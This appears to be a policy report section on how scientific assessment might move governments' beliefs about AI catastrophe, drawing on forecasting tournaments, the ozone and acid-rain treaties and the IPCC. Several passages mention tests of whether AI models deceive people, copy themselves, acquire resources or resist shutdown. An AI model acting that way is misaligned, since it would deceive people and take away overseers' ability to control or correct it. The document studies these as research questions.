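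Independence is a demanding condition. Five reports that review the same experiment are worth little more than one.

Reassuring evidence, by contrast, would narrow the gap at once. If both governments thought a finding was five times more likely in a world without the danger, the sceptical government's estimate would fall from 1 to 0.2 per cent and the worried government's from 20 to 4.8 per cent, reducing the gap from 19 points to less than five. An assessment that reports only alarming results therefore leaves out the findings that could bring the two governments' estimates together fastest.

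All of this assumes that the two governments agree on the likelihood ratio. Officials in the sceptical government might believe that testers who try hard enough can get any model to deceive someone. They would then consider the result equally likely whether or not the danger was real, so their ratio would be one, and their estimate would stay at 1 per cent while the worried government's rose to 56. Repeating the experiment would not change their estimate, but a study of how often the same test produces deception in models that everyone considers harmless might. An assessment body can review such studies, or ask others to do them, without saying how worried anyone should be.

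### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, proved that two rational people who start with the same probabilities, or priors, cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states the theorem, their rationality and current estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows these things about the other, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

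An example shows why the theorem works. Two analysts both start at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1/9. One privately reads a finding that triples her odds, which takes her to 25 per cent. The other privately reads an independent finding that cuts his odds to a third, which takes him to 3.6 per cent. When they exchange estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because both know where the other started. The two findings cancel out, so both analysts return to 10 per cent. Because they had the same starting point, their estimates could differ only because they had different information.

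This reasoning fails when the priors differ. If the sceptical government learns that the worried one puts the probability at 20 per cent, it cannot infer that it has missed some evidence, because the worried government believed 20 per cent before it had seen any. The two could share all their evidence and still have odds that differ by a factor of 24.75. The article calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and adds that the obstacles to sharing data can also keep people from learning each other's honest estimates. This problem is acute for governments because they seldom publish estimates.

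A government might, however, ask why another capable government started at 20 per cent, and treat the disagreement itself as a reason to doubt its own judgement. According to the article, a party to a disagreement should ideally do this. How far it should adjust its belief depends on whether the other side formed its starting belief in a way that tends to produce accurate beliefs. Officials who think a rival's stated fears serve its interests have little reason to adjust.

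### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether argument can resolve such disagreements about AI. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records of prediction. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe before 2100 at 12 per cent, and human extinction at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13 and 0.38 per cent.

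*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, although the organisers gave participants incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

Some of the shorter-term questions have since been answered, which offers another way to choose between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four measures of AI performance, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025,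 which the experts had expected in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

These results do not show that the experts were also right about the danger. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the tournament's subjects, including climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Sceptics who studied this record would have good reason to expect AI to advance faster than they had thought, but much less reason to change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because forecasting a test score and forecasting the end of civilisation may be different skills. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

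### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants had not spent long enough on AI or had never heard the best case for concern. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second project, which the institute ran in April and May 2023 to test this suspicion. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds.

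The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent in a video call every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read background material and questioned outside experts.

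The forecasters were estimating the risk of an "existential catastrophe" before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
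| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. The medians converged somewhat, but arguments seem to be only part of the reason. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and the group's mean fell while its median rose.

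Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, both groups described their opponents' case much as the opponents did. A few people still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. Summarising an argument may also be easier than grasping why anyone finds it convincing.

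The two groups agreed about more than you would expect from their headline numbers. The median member of each put the chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 at about 90 per cent. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery. But they differed greatly about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which matters to a government deciding what to do this decade. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

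Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants started from what happened to many large mammals when humans arrived, and expected something similar once AI became much more capable than people. Researchers studying AI could not test either starting point in the next year.

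The strict definition of catastrophe may exaggerate the gap, but the gap remained wide under a looser one. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the institute's online summary, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the focus on extinction, which he thought was perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. The organisers had tried one looser question, about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1 per cent and the concerned group's to 32 per cent.

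The experiment was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of the concerned participants. The experiment also tested arguments much more than evidence, since the two groups mostly discussed material everyone could already read. Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of responses described some change of belief and 24 per cent described none. Another 41 per cent described a complicated outcome, often because the work had shown when each theory held.

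### Experts dispute facts less than forecasts and causes

Koçak and colleagues used Lex Fridman's podcast to measure where such disagreements begin. Across nearly 500 episodes, they found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones, and paired each with those on the other side. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs.

Their language models then looked for the claims on which each pair of arguments differed. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a deeper one were resolved. For example, two people may disagree about whether safety research will keep up only because they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

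| Type of claim, in arguments about existential risk | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

This is a problem for the idea of a shared factual baseline. Speakers used current facts more than any other kind of claim, but disagreed about them only half as often as their share of the arguments would suggest. An assessment that established today's facts beyond doubt would leave about four fifths of the root disagreements unresolved. Better evidence about causes could help with many of the rest, for instance research on whether AI systems tend to acquire goals their designers did not intend. Forecasts are harder to settle in advance, and an assessment can do little more than record what each side expects so that the predictions can be checked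 against later events.

The pattern depends on the subject. On jobs, almost half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. On AI companions, questions of value and definition were more prominent, though there were too few arguments to be confident of this. Optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in only about a quarter of those pairs. In the rest, they made different claims that could both be true.

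Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The larger doubt is whether a language model can tell a disagreement about values from one about facts when speakers leave so much unsaid. Koçak and colleagues answer that Rosenberg and colleagues' project, in which opponents could question each other for weeks, also suggested that the disagreement was more about causes and forecasts than about morals.

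### Climate negotiators at the Paris conference

None of these people had to defend a national position. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied people who did, through an experiment at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. It involved 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries. Over half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations.

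In individual interviews, the researchers asked each participant to assign probabilities to four ranges of warming by 2100, from below 2°C to above 4°C. They then showed participants what the main climate models predicted if emissions followed a path based on countries' pledges, and asked for new probabilities on that assumption. They put the same questions to 140 business students in Europe who had trained for a simulated climate negotiation.

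About 19 per cent of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61 per cent moved towards them, and 18 per cent changed none of their four answers. Overall, the policymakers' new estimates were closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecasts. The students started with similar beliefs but moved further towards the forecasts, and a quarter adopted them almost exactly. Within the Paris group, negotiators' new estimates were further from the forecasts than those of officials who were not negotiating.

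This resistance may be rational, since Bosetti and colleagues note that someone who knows of controversies about the models could reasonably give more weight to his or her own view. Policymakers were also more confident in their first answers than the students were, with a median of 5 against 4 on a seven-point scale. But confidence does not explain the negotiators' behaviour, because they were no more confident than the other officials and their confidence did not predict how far they stayed from the forecasts. They may have been reluctant, knowingly or not, to give a number that differed from their country's position.

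An earlier draft by Bosetti and colleagues offers another explanation. The first question left emissions after 2030 open, while the second told people to assume a particular path. Experienced officials who doubted that path may have answered based on what they expected instead. If so, the experiment overstates how strongly they resisted the climate science, because they were partly resisting an assumption about politics.

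The first answers also varied by region. Representatives of emerging economies and of countries vulnerable to climate change gave warming above 4°C a higher probability than others did. This fits the idea that a country's situation shapes its assumptions about risk, though officials from exposed countries may simply have had more reason to study the subject.

The way the forecasts were presented made some difference. Bosetti and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of three charts, all of which showed the average forecast and the range containing 90 per cent of the models' predictions. One chart also showed each model's forecast as a dot, and policymakers who saw it were more likely to move their own estimates close to the models' forecasts, except on warming above 4°C. The students responded about equally to all three charts. Officials may trust a range more when they can see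 the separate estimates behind it and how closely they cluster. An AI assessment could similarly print each forecaster's estimate beside the summary, which would also keep minority views visible. Nobody knows whether this would work as well for AI, where forecasts often come from individual judgement rather than physical models.

### Which findings move whom

The adversarial collaboration provides the most direct evidence about which findings would change people's minds on AI. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might change a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Forecasters gave quick estimates for 33 of them and studied four in depth. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event occurred. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the expected effect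 of each answer on the disagreement.

One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would on average have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

This is partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by probability. Someone at 0.1 per cent therefore cannot see more than a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 1 per cent, or they should already have raised their estimate. Likewise, the sceptical government at 1 per cent should see at most a 3 per cent chance that evidence will take it above one third. Such a government has little reason to expect an assessment,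 however good, to change its policy.

A surprising event could also change a sceptic's estimate by more than the average suggests. To illustrate the strength of the better cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and the chance of some event at 20 per cent. If the event happened, his estimate of the risk would rise to about 3.4 per cent, and if it did not, his estimate would fall to 0.4 per cent. The event has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Moving the median sceptic to the concerned group's final estimate would take four or five independent findings of that strength.

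Theoretical arguments had rarely persuaded the sceptics, but they said a real system that sought power in harmful ways would, as would the development of new lethal technologies. The concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment. They would also have become less worried if years passed without testers finding the abilities in the METR question. A negative result from a serious test can therefore narrow the gap as much as a positive one, and assessors should report it just as prominently.

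Near-term economic effects and progress on many ordinary measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups. Assessments of AI cover such trends in detail, including how long a task the best systems can complete. These figures help governments prepare, but they may do little to reconcile people who disagree about catastrophe. In 2023 both groups already expected very capable AI this century, so further evidence of progress would mostly confirm what they believed.

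Even a demonstration may not affect sceptics as they predict. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people can imagine different things when they hear that an AI "resists being shut down". A worried person pictures a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures something that meets the definition only on a technicality. Each may then see a real case as confirming what they had imagined. Bommasani's proposed "if-then" protocols would reduce this problem if people agreed on the details of the test beforehand.

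For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, because a shift among people whose judgement one trusts suggests they have learned something. The finding also suggests who should deliver the evidence. A sceptical finance ministry might pay more attention to a change of view among its own country's scientists than to the same conclusion from a UN panel, though none of these studies tested this on a government.

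Findings about individual officials may not hold for governments. Bosetti and colleagues measured what officials said in an interview, but did not measure whether any delegation changed its position. A negotiator who privately accepts a forecast still has to follow instructions, and the minister who issues them must persuade colleagues who may never have seen the evidence. A government's position can also change without any official revising a belief, as may have happened when the United States reversed its vote on military AI.

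## Ozone and acid rain: whether assessment changed governments' positions

The history of two pollution treaties comes fairly close to a test of whether scientific assessment changes governments' positions. During the 1980s, several governments that had opposed limits on ozone-depleting chemicals or on sulphur came to accept them, and scientists had already studied both problems. The order of events helps separate the influence of the science from that of money and politics.

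### What negotiators knew about ozone, and when

The ozone layer is a thin scattering of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet radiation harmful to living cells. In 1974, before anyone had observed any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and electronics, were putting the layer at risk. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. Other researchers had suggested a year earlier that chlorine there could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades.

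The United States acted on the theory early. In 1977 Congress let the environmental regulator control substances that it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere and endanger health, without waiting for proof. The government also banned most CFC spray cans. The European Community (EC) resisted international controls for another decade. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the EC relied largely on the data and arguments of a few manufacturers. His delegation came across an official EC instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

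| Date | What experts had found | What they did not know | What governments and companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–77 | CFCs could, in theory, destroy ozone | Whether ozone was falling | The US restricted spray cans |
| 1985–86 | Ozone over Antarctica fell sharply each spring | Why it fell, and whether ozone was falling elsewhere | Governments signed a convention without fixed cuts; American industry accepted international controls |
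| September 1987 | Continued growth in CFC use could cause large losses | The cause of the Antarctic hole | The Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs |
| March 1988 | Ozone had fallen over populated parts of the northern hemisphere | How much more would be lost | DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed a complete phase-out |
| 1989–90 | Companies could replace almost all CFCs by 2000 | What would replace the rest | Governments agreed in London to end production of the main CFCs by 2000 |
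| 1991–92 | Losses were worse than expected, and substitutes were spreading fast | When the layer would recover | Governments moved the deadline to 1996 |

The international assessment of the mid-1980s gave the two sides a common body of data. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year from 1984, under American leadership, and the sponsors included the European Commission and the West German research ministry. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* ran to nearly 1,100 pages, but it could not show that CFCs had already thinned the ozone layer. When negotiators met in Montreal two years later, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. The few available readings of ground-level ultraviolet radiation had fallen.

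The Antarctic ozone hole was not proof either, because most scientists in 1987 still considered it an anomaly, possibly with a natural cause. British scientists had reported in 1985 that early spring ozone over their station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish figures so hard to believe, and satellites had missed the drop because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the models' predictions. Benedick recalls that the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped financing the Antarctic team in 1985. American chemical manufacturers paid for the work instead, because they wanted to resolve the uncertainty one way or the other.

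Better evidence arrived soon after the signing. An expedition to Antarctica reported high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had reviewed all the measurements, reported small but significant losses over the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. Benedick says the panel also implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, objects that the panel agreed on the decline but not on its causes. Benedick and Grundmann may partly have different places in mind, since the evidence from Antarctica was more direct than the evidence about small losses elsewhere.

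### Experts, framing and the Antarctic hole

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) gives most of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials, who gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write policy. Without the chemists, hardly anyone would have suspected CFCs. DuPont's behaviour also supports this account. In 1986 the company had accepted only a cap on future growth, but it endorsed a complete phase-out shortly after the Trends Panel reported. Its managers later attributed the decision to the growing evidence.

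Haas's account is hard to test because of whom he counted as experts. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a list based on his work, includes Rowland and Molina, but also Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and another senior State Department official. If Benedick belongs to the community, American policy is not independent evidence of the community's influence. Britain and France had access to the same science and kept resisting stronger controls even after signing.

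Participants also wrote much of the history. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) presents articles by scientists, diplomats and regulators who were closely involved. They know the details best, but they also have reason to believe their work mattered.

Karen Litfin tried to apply Haas's theory to ozone and found that the evidence did not fit. Parson (1997) reviewed her book in *International Environmental Negotiations* and summarised her alternative, in which attention turned in 1986 to what would happen if CFC production kept growing for decades. At an illustrative growth rate of 3 per cent a year, production would double in about 23 years and more than quadruple in 50. Officials who looked that far ahead could see a serious danger even in models that predicted little ozone loss at existing emissions.

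Litfin also believed that the hole influenced negotiators who claimed to be ignoring it, because it made reassuring interpretations of the science harder to defend. Technically trained officials, whom she called "knowledge brokers", selected and interpreted findings for the negotiators. Her strongest evidence is that governments agreed to deep cuts before anyone had proved that CFCs were causing damage. Framing explains less well why the Americans and Europeans, who had all heard about the hole, still wanted different treaties. Parson adds that her method did not let her test other explanations against her own.

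After 1987 experts agreed on a measure that governments could use, the concentration of chlorine in the stratosphere. The natural level is 0.6 parts per billion. No effect on ozone was evident until the level passed two, when the Antarctic hole opened. By 1988 the level was three and rising. Holding it at three would have made the hole permanent, so governments had to bring it back to two or less. They could compare timetables by the chlorine each would leave, without agreeing on exactly how much ozone that chlorine would destroy.

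These figures also show the risk of waiting for a trigger. Chlorine had more than tripled before any damage appeared, and Parson notes that scientists took ten years to establish that ozone was declining worldwide. Negotiators had considered conditional commitments in the early 1980s, but the Montreal Protocol combined an immediate obligation with regular reviews. A government that doubted the danger could therefore accept a modest obligation, though it had to expect pressure to go further.

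### Technical panels and substitutes

Parson's article in Issues in Science and Technology, *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, put more emphasis on the experts who worked out how to replace CFCs. In 1979, two American studies estimated that the country could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent and 50 per cent respectively, at any price. Supporters of deeper cuts could not rebut industry's claims, because industry had most of the expertise. Ten years later, a technology panel under the Montreal Protocol judged that existing technology could reduce use of the five controlled CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000.

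Companies had developed new technology in the meantime, but their incentives had also changed. In 1979 they could hope to block controls by insisting that replacement was too difficult. After 1987 companies that relied on CFCs faced a binding 50 per cent cut and wanted help meeting it. The panel set up separate working groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols, and staffed them mainly with experts from companies that used the chemicals. CFC producers could not take part until 1990, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. Participants learned from competitors' engineers and gained valuable information about the new market.

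Their conflicting interests helped keep the advice honest. A company selling a substitute might exaggerate how well it worked, but a potential buyer in the same working group knew enough to challenge the claim and would bear the cost of a bad choice. Governments rarely disputed the panel's conclusions, and critics called it too timid about as often as too bold. In Parson's account, good technical assessment depended on a treaty that already had some force.

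Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, doubts that the panel's first report changed much. By 1989 the main producers had already accepted an eventual phase-out, and the EC and the United States had each announced one for 2000. The panel probably had more influence on the next revision. In 1991 it judged that virtually all use of CFCs could end between 1995 and 1997, and in 1992 governments chose 1996. Progress had been fastest with the solvent CFC-113, where producers had expected the most trouble. Electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards, and worldwide use fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

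The panel's advice could also favour slower action. In 1995 it considered HCFCs, substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to the ozone layer. It found that ending their use by 2015 was feasible but would cost too much, because existing cooling equipment would last beyond that date. Governments chose 2020, with a further ten years to service old equipment. Environmental groups complained that industry had got its way.

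### Whether interests decided the outcome

Sceptics can explain much of this history by costs and profits. Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States expected such large benefits from protecting the ozone layer that it would have gained even if it had acted alone. Five companies in four countries dominated world production of CFCs, which accounted for only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987. The spray-can ban had also put American producers at a disadvantage, so they wanted their European competitors to face controls too. Orszag and Dinan (2011) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain, which had been reluctant on ozone, actively supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States generally opposed binding ones. It seems that neither government was simply more willing than the other to follow science.

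But the American calculation depended on science. Most of the expected benefit was avoided harm to Americans' health, which nobody could have estimated without a theory of how CFCs affect ozone. Haas had in mind this kind of interest, one that officials discover through research.

Cheap substitutes also explain the later tightening of the treaty better than they explain the original agreement. In 1987 both producers and users denied that a complete phase-out was feasible. DuPont had revived its research on substitutes only in 1986, and in 1988 the industry did not expect to sell the leading replacement refrigerant before 1993. The treaty encouraged companies to invest in substitutes by assuring them that the CFC market would shrink. The United States also had fewer easy cuts left than Europe because it had already removed CFCs from most spray cans, yet it pressed for stronger controls.

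The evidence fits different explanations at different stages. In 1987 American pressure, fear of long-term CFC growth and the shock of the ozone hole probably mattered more than any assessment, though the assessment confined the argument to agreed facts. The Trends Panel's report then had an unusually quick effect on DuPont, which was well placed to profit from a change of policy. Falkner notes that the report did not prescribe a phase-out and that most companies using CFCs continued to defend the original limits. By the time the EC accepted a phase-out in 1989, the evidence was stronger but the remedy was also cheaper, so the EC's change of position does not refute the sceptics, who would want to see a government accept a costly remedy because of the evidence.

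### Acid rain

Acid rain raised a more awkward question of blame, because one country's power stations could damage another country's lakes and forests. In 1979 governments from both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which supported joint monitoring but did not require specific cuts. Scientists used measurements, models and emissions records to build tables estimating how much of each country's pollution falls on its own territory and how much on other countries. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* calls these tables source-receptor matrices.

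West Germany and Britain both resisted sulphur cuts at first. West Germany changed its position in 1982, amid public alarm that its own forests were dying, and soon imposed strict limits on its power stations. The forests later proved more resilient than many Germans had feared, so the scientific warning that helped to move the government was not entirely right. Britain, whose pollution often blew towards Scandinavia, refused to sign the 1985 sulphur protocol, arguing that the science was too uncertain. It accepted European limits on large power stations in 1988 and signed the next sulphur protocol in 1994. By then electricity companies were replacing coal with gas for commercial reasons, which made the cuts much cheaper. Evidence of damage at home seems to have mattered more to West Germany, while falling costs mattered more to Britain.

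Under the 1985 protocol, 21 countries had to reduce sulphur emissions or their flow across borders by 30 per cent by 1993. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, governments reached that agreement without an integrated model. The uniform target was easy to understand, and the parties met it, but it did not depend on where the sulphur fell or how much damage it did there.

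Negotiators of the 1994 protocol used critical loads and a computer model called RAINS. A critical load is the most pollution an ecosystem can receive each year without likely long-term harm, and it varies with local conditions such as soil. RAINS came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna founded by scientific organisations from East and West. The model combined emissions, their movement through the air, critical loads and the cost of reductions, so negotiators could search for the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection.

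An invented example shows how this changes a negotiation. Country A emits 100 units of sulphur and its neighbour B emits 50. A fifth of A's sulphur and two fifths of B's fall on a forest in B, so the forest receives 20 units from each country. The forest's critical load is 25 units, so deposition must fall by 15. A can cut its emissions at a cost of 1 per unit. B has already made its cheapest cuts, so further cuts would cost it 3 per unit.

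| Plan | A's cut | B's cut | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 37.5 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 56.25 | 93.75 |
| Cheapest plan | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |

Until the two countries accept the figures, A can deny that its sulphur reaches the forest, and B can blame A for all the damage. Once they accept them, they know that each causes half the damage and that both plans would protect the forest. The remaining dispute is about money. A will object to the cheapest plan because it would pay 37.5 more than under equal cuts, or twice as much. But B would save 56.25, so it could pay A any amount between 37.5 and 56.25, and both would be better off than with equal cuts.

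RAINS cannot be used to judge whether the cheapest plan is fair. According to IIASA, negotiators made a political choice in 1994 to adopt cost-effectiveness as a guiding principle. IIASA also claims in *The RAINS Model* that a later agreement covering several pollutants would have been impossible without a model of this kind. That is plausible given how many pollutants and countries were involved, but IIASA built the model and so has an interest in crediting it. West Germany and Britain had first accepted cuts years before the 1994 protocol, so RAINS does not explain those decisions. It helped governments that were already willing to act decide how much each would do.

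### How far the same conditions hold for AI

In both cases experts could eventually measure the harm and trace it to its sources, and companies could replace the polluting chemicals or clean up their emissions. Governments also had relatively few producers to regulate, though sulphur had more than CFCs because it came from power stations all over Europe.

AI researchers can measure some harms, such as cyberattacks, and can test a model repeatedly before its release. Ozone scientists could not test the effects of CFCs on the real atmosphere in advance. But AI has no agreed equivalent of chlorine concentration, a single number that links what developers do to the danger governments want to avoid. Computing power is easy to count but is a much less reliable guide to risk. The Montreal negotiators signed without measurements showing a global loss of ozone, so AI negotiators need not wait for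 a catastrophe either. But they would need a theory of the danger that both governments found credible. The AI incidents of 2026 might shock governments as the Antarctic ozone hole did, if officials do not dismiss them as anomalies.

The developers of the most capable AI models are easy to identify, because training these models requires large data centres and a developer knows which models it has trained. Tracing harm to a particular model is harder. Chlorine from CFCs could be traced to a small industry because CFCs do not occur naturally in the stratosphere. By contrast, someone who uses an open-weight model in an attack may leave no evidence of which model it was, and several models might have provided the same help. Loss of control has not yet happened on a catastrophic scale, so there is no past damage to divide among countries, and an AI version of RAINS would have to rely on disputed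 forecasts for this risk.

The greatest difference between ozone and AI is probably the availability of substitutes. Ozone damage was a side effect of CFCs, and refrigerators worked just as well without it. With AI, the capability that makes a system valuable may also make it dangerous. But AI may be easier to restrict in some ways. Limits on the most capable future models would leave people free to use existing ones, whereas American carmakers warned that 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for their air conditioning. Less capable or more specialised systems could also do many of the jobs that companies want frontier models for.

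AI development is at least as concentrated as CFC production was. Most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States and China, so a deal between those two governments would cover most of it. But they are military rivals, and no country expected CFCs to decide the balance of power. The number of producers may also grow as training becomes cheaper and more developers publish their models' weights.

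AI companies would also have less reason to cooperate than DuPont did. DuPont could give up CFCs without endangering its business and hoped to sell their replacements, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI for their revenue. Unless safer systems become profitable or governments impose binding limits, these companies have little commercial reason to send their best engineers to show regulators how much they could give up.

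## Climate change: agreed science and disputed duties

Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so cutting greenhouse gases costs far more than replacing CFCs did. Climate change therefore tests, more severely than ozone did, what an assessment can achieve when powerful countries expect to lose from acting on it. Governments have also committed themselves to the science to an unusual degree. For more than thirty years, their delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have agreed on the wording of its main findings, while governments have disputed who should cut emissions and who should pay.

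### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments decide by consensus what reports it will produce, when, and on what budget. Hundreds of scientists, unpaid by the IPCC, then review existing research in cycles of five to seven years. One working group covers the physical science, a second covers the effects of warming and how people can adapt, and a third covers ways to reduce emissions. A synthesis report combines their findings.

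Governments and other organisations nominate the authors, and a bureau of experts chooses among them. According to Bommasani, the bureau looks for expertise and a balance of regions, genders, disciplines and institutions. The Reuters article *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that just over half of the lead authors and editors of the next reports come from developing countries or economies in transition.

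Outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Authors who disagree discuss the point instead of voting on it. If they still cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to probabilities ("likely" means at least 66 per cent), and they can describe rival interpretations in the text.

In the last stage, delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors. Because they decide by consensus, one delegation can hold up a sentence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the scientists remain responsible for judging the evidence and drafting the reports. The UN's AI panel has no line-by-line review by delegates.

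### What approval buys

Governments find it harder to disown findings they have approved. Once delegates adopt a summary, its findings count as a factual basis that all governments recognise, according to the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026).

This helped during the first "global stocktake", which ended in 2023. The Paris Agreement requires these reviews of collective progress every five years. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, said in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable that IPCC authors attended the stocktake's workshops and pushed back on countries' arguments. He said they were able to establish that national pledges fell far short of the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that cutting emissions was relatively cheap.

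Approval did much less to bind governments in 2018. They had asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming when they adopted the Paris Agreement, and their delegates approved its summary in South Korea in October 2018. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only agree to "note" it. American delegates said that welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it. The negotiators could not reach consensus, so they dropped the disputed sentence, and the conference's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" instead.

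None of the four governments had blocked the summary in October. They could accept it as an account of the research and still refuse to treat it as a reason for deeper cuts. The United States distinguished between approving a text and endorsing it, which shows how a determined government can escape some of the commitment that approval is meant to create.

### Delay and cautious wording

Approval takes time, and the March 2023 meeting at which governments approved the sixth synthesis report overran by two full days, according to Quartz. Overruns can also exclude some countries from decisions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that when a session in Hangzhou, China, overran, many delegations from small island states and the least developed countries had already left, and the others made the final decisions without them.

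The delay would be more serious in AI. Even at the slowest rate the UN panel reports, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete would double about ten times during a six-year assessment cycle.

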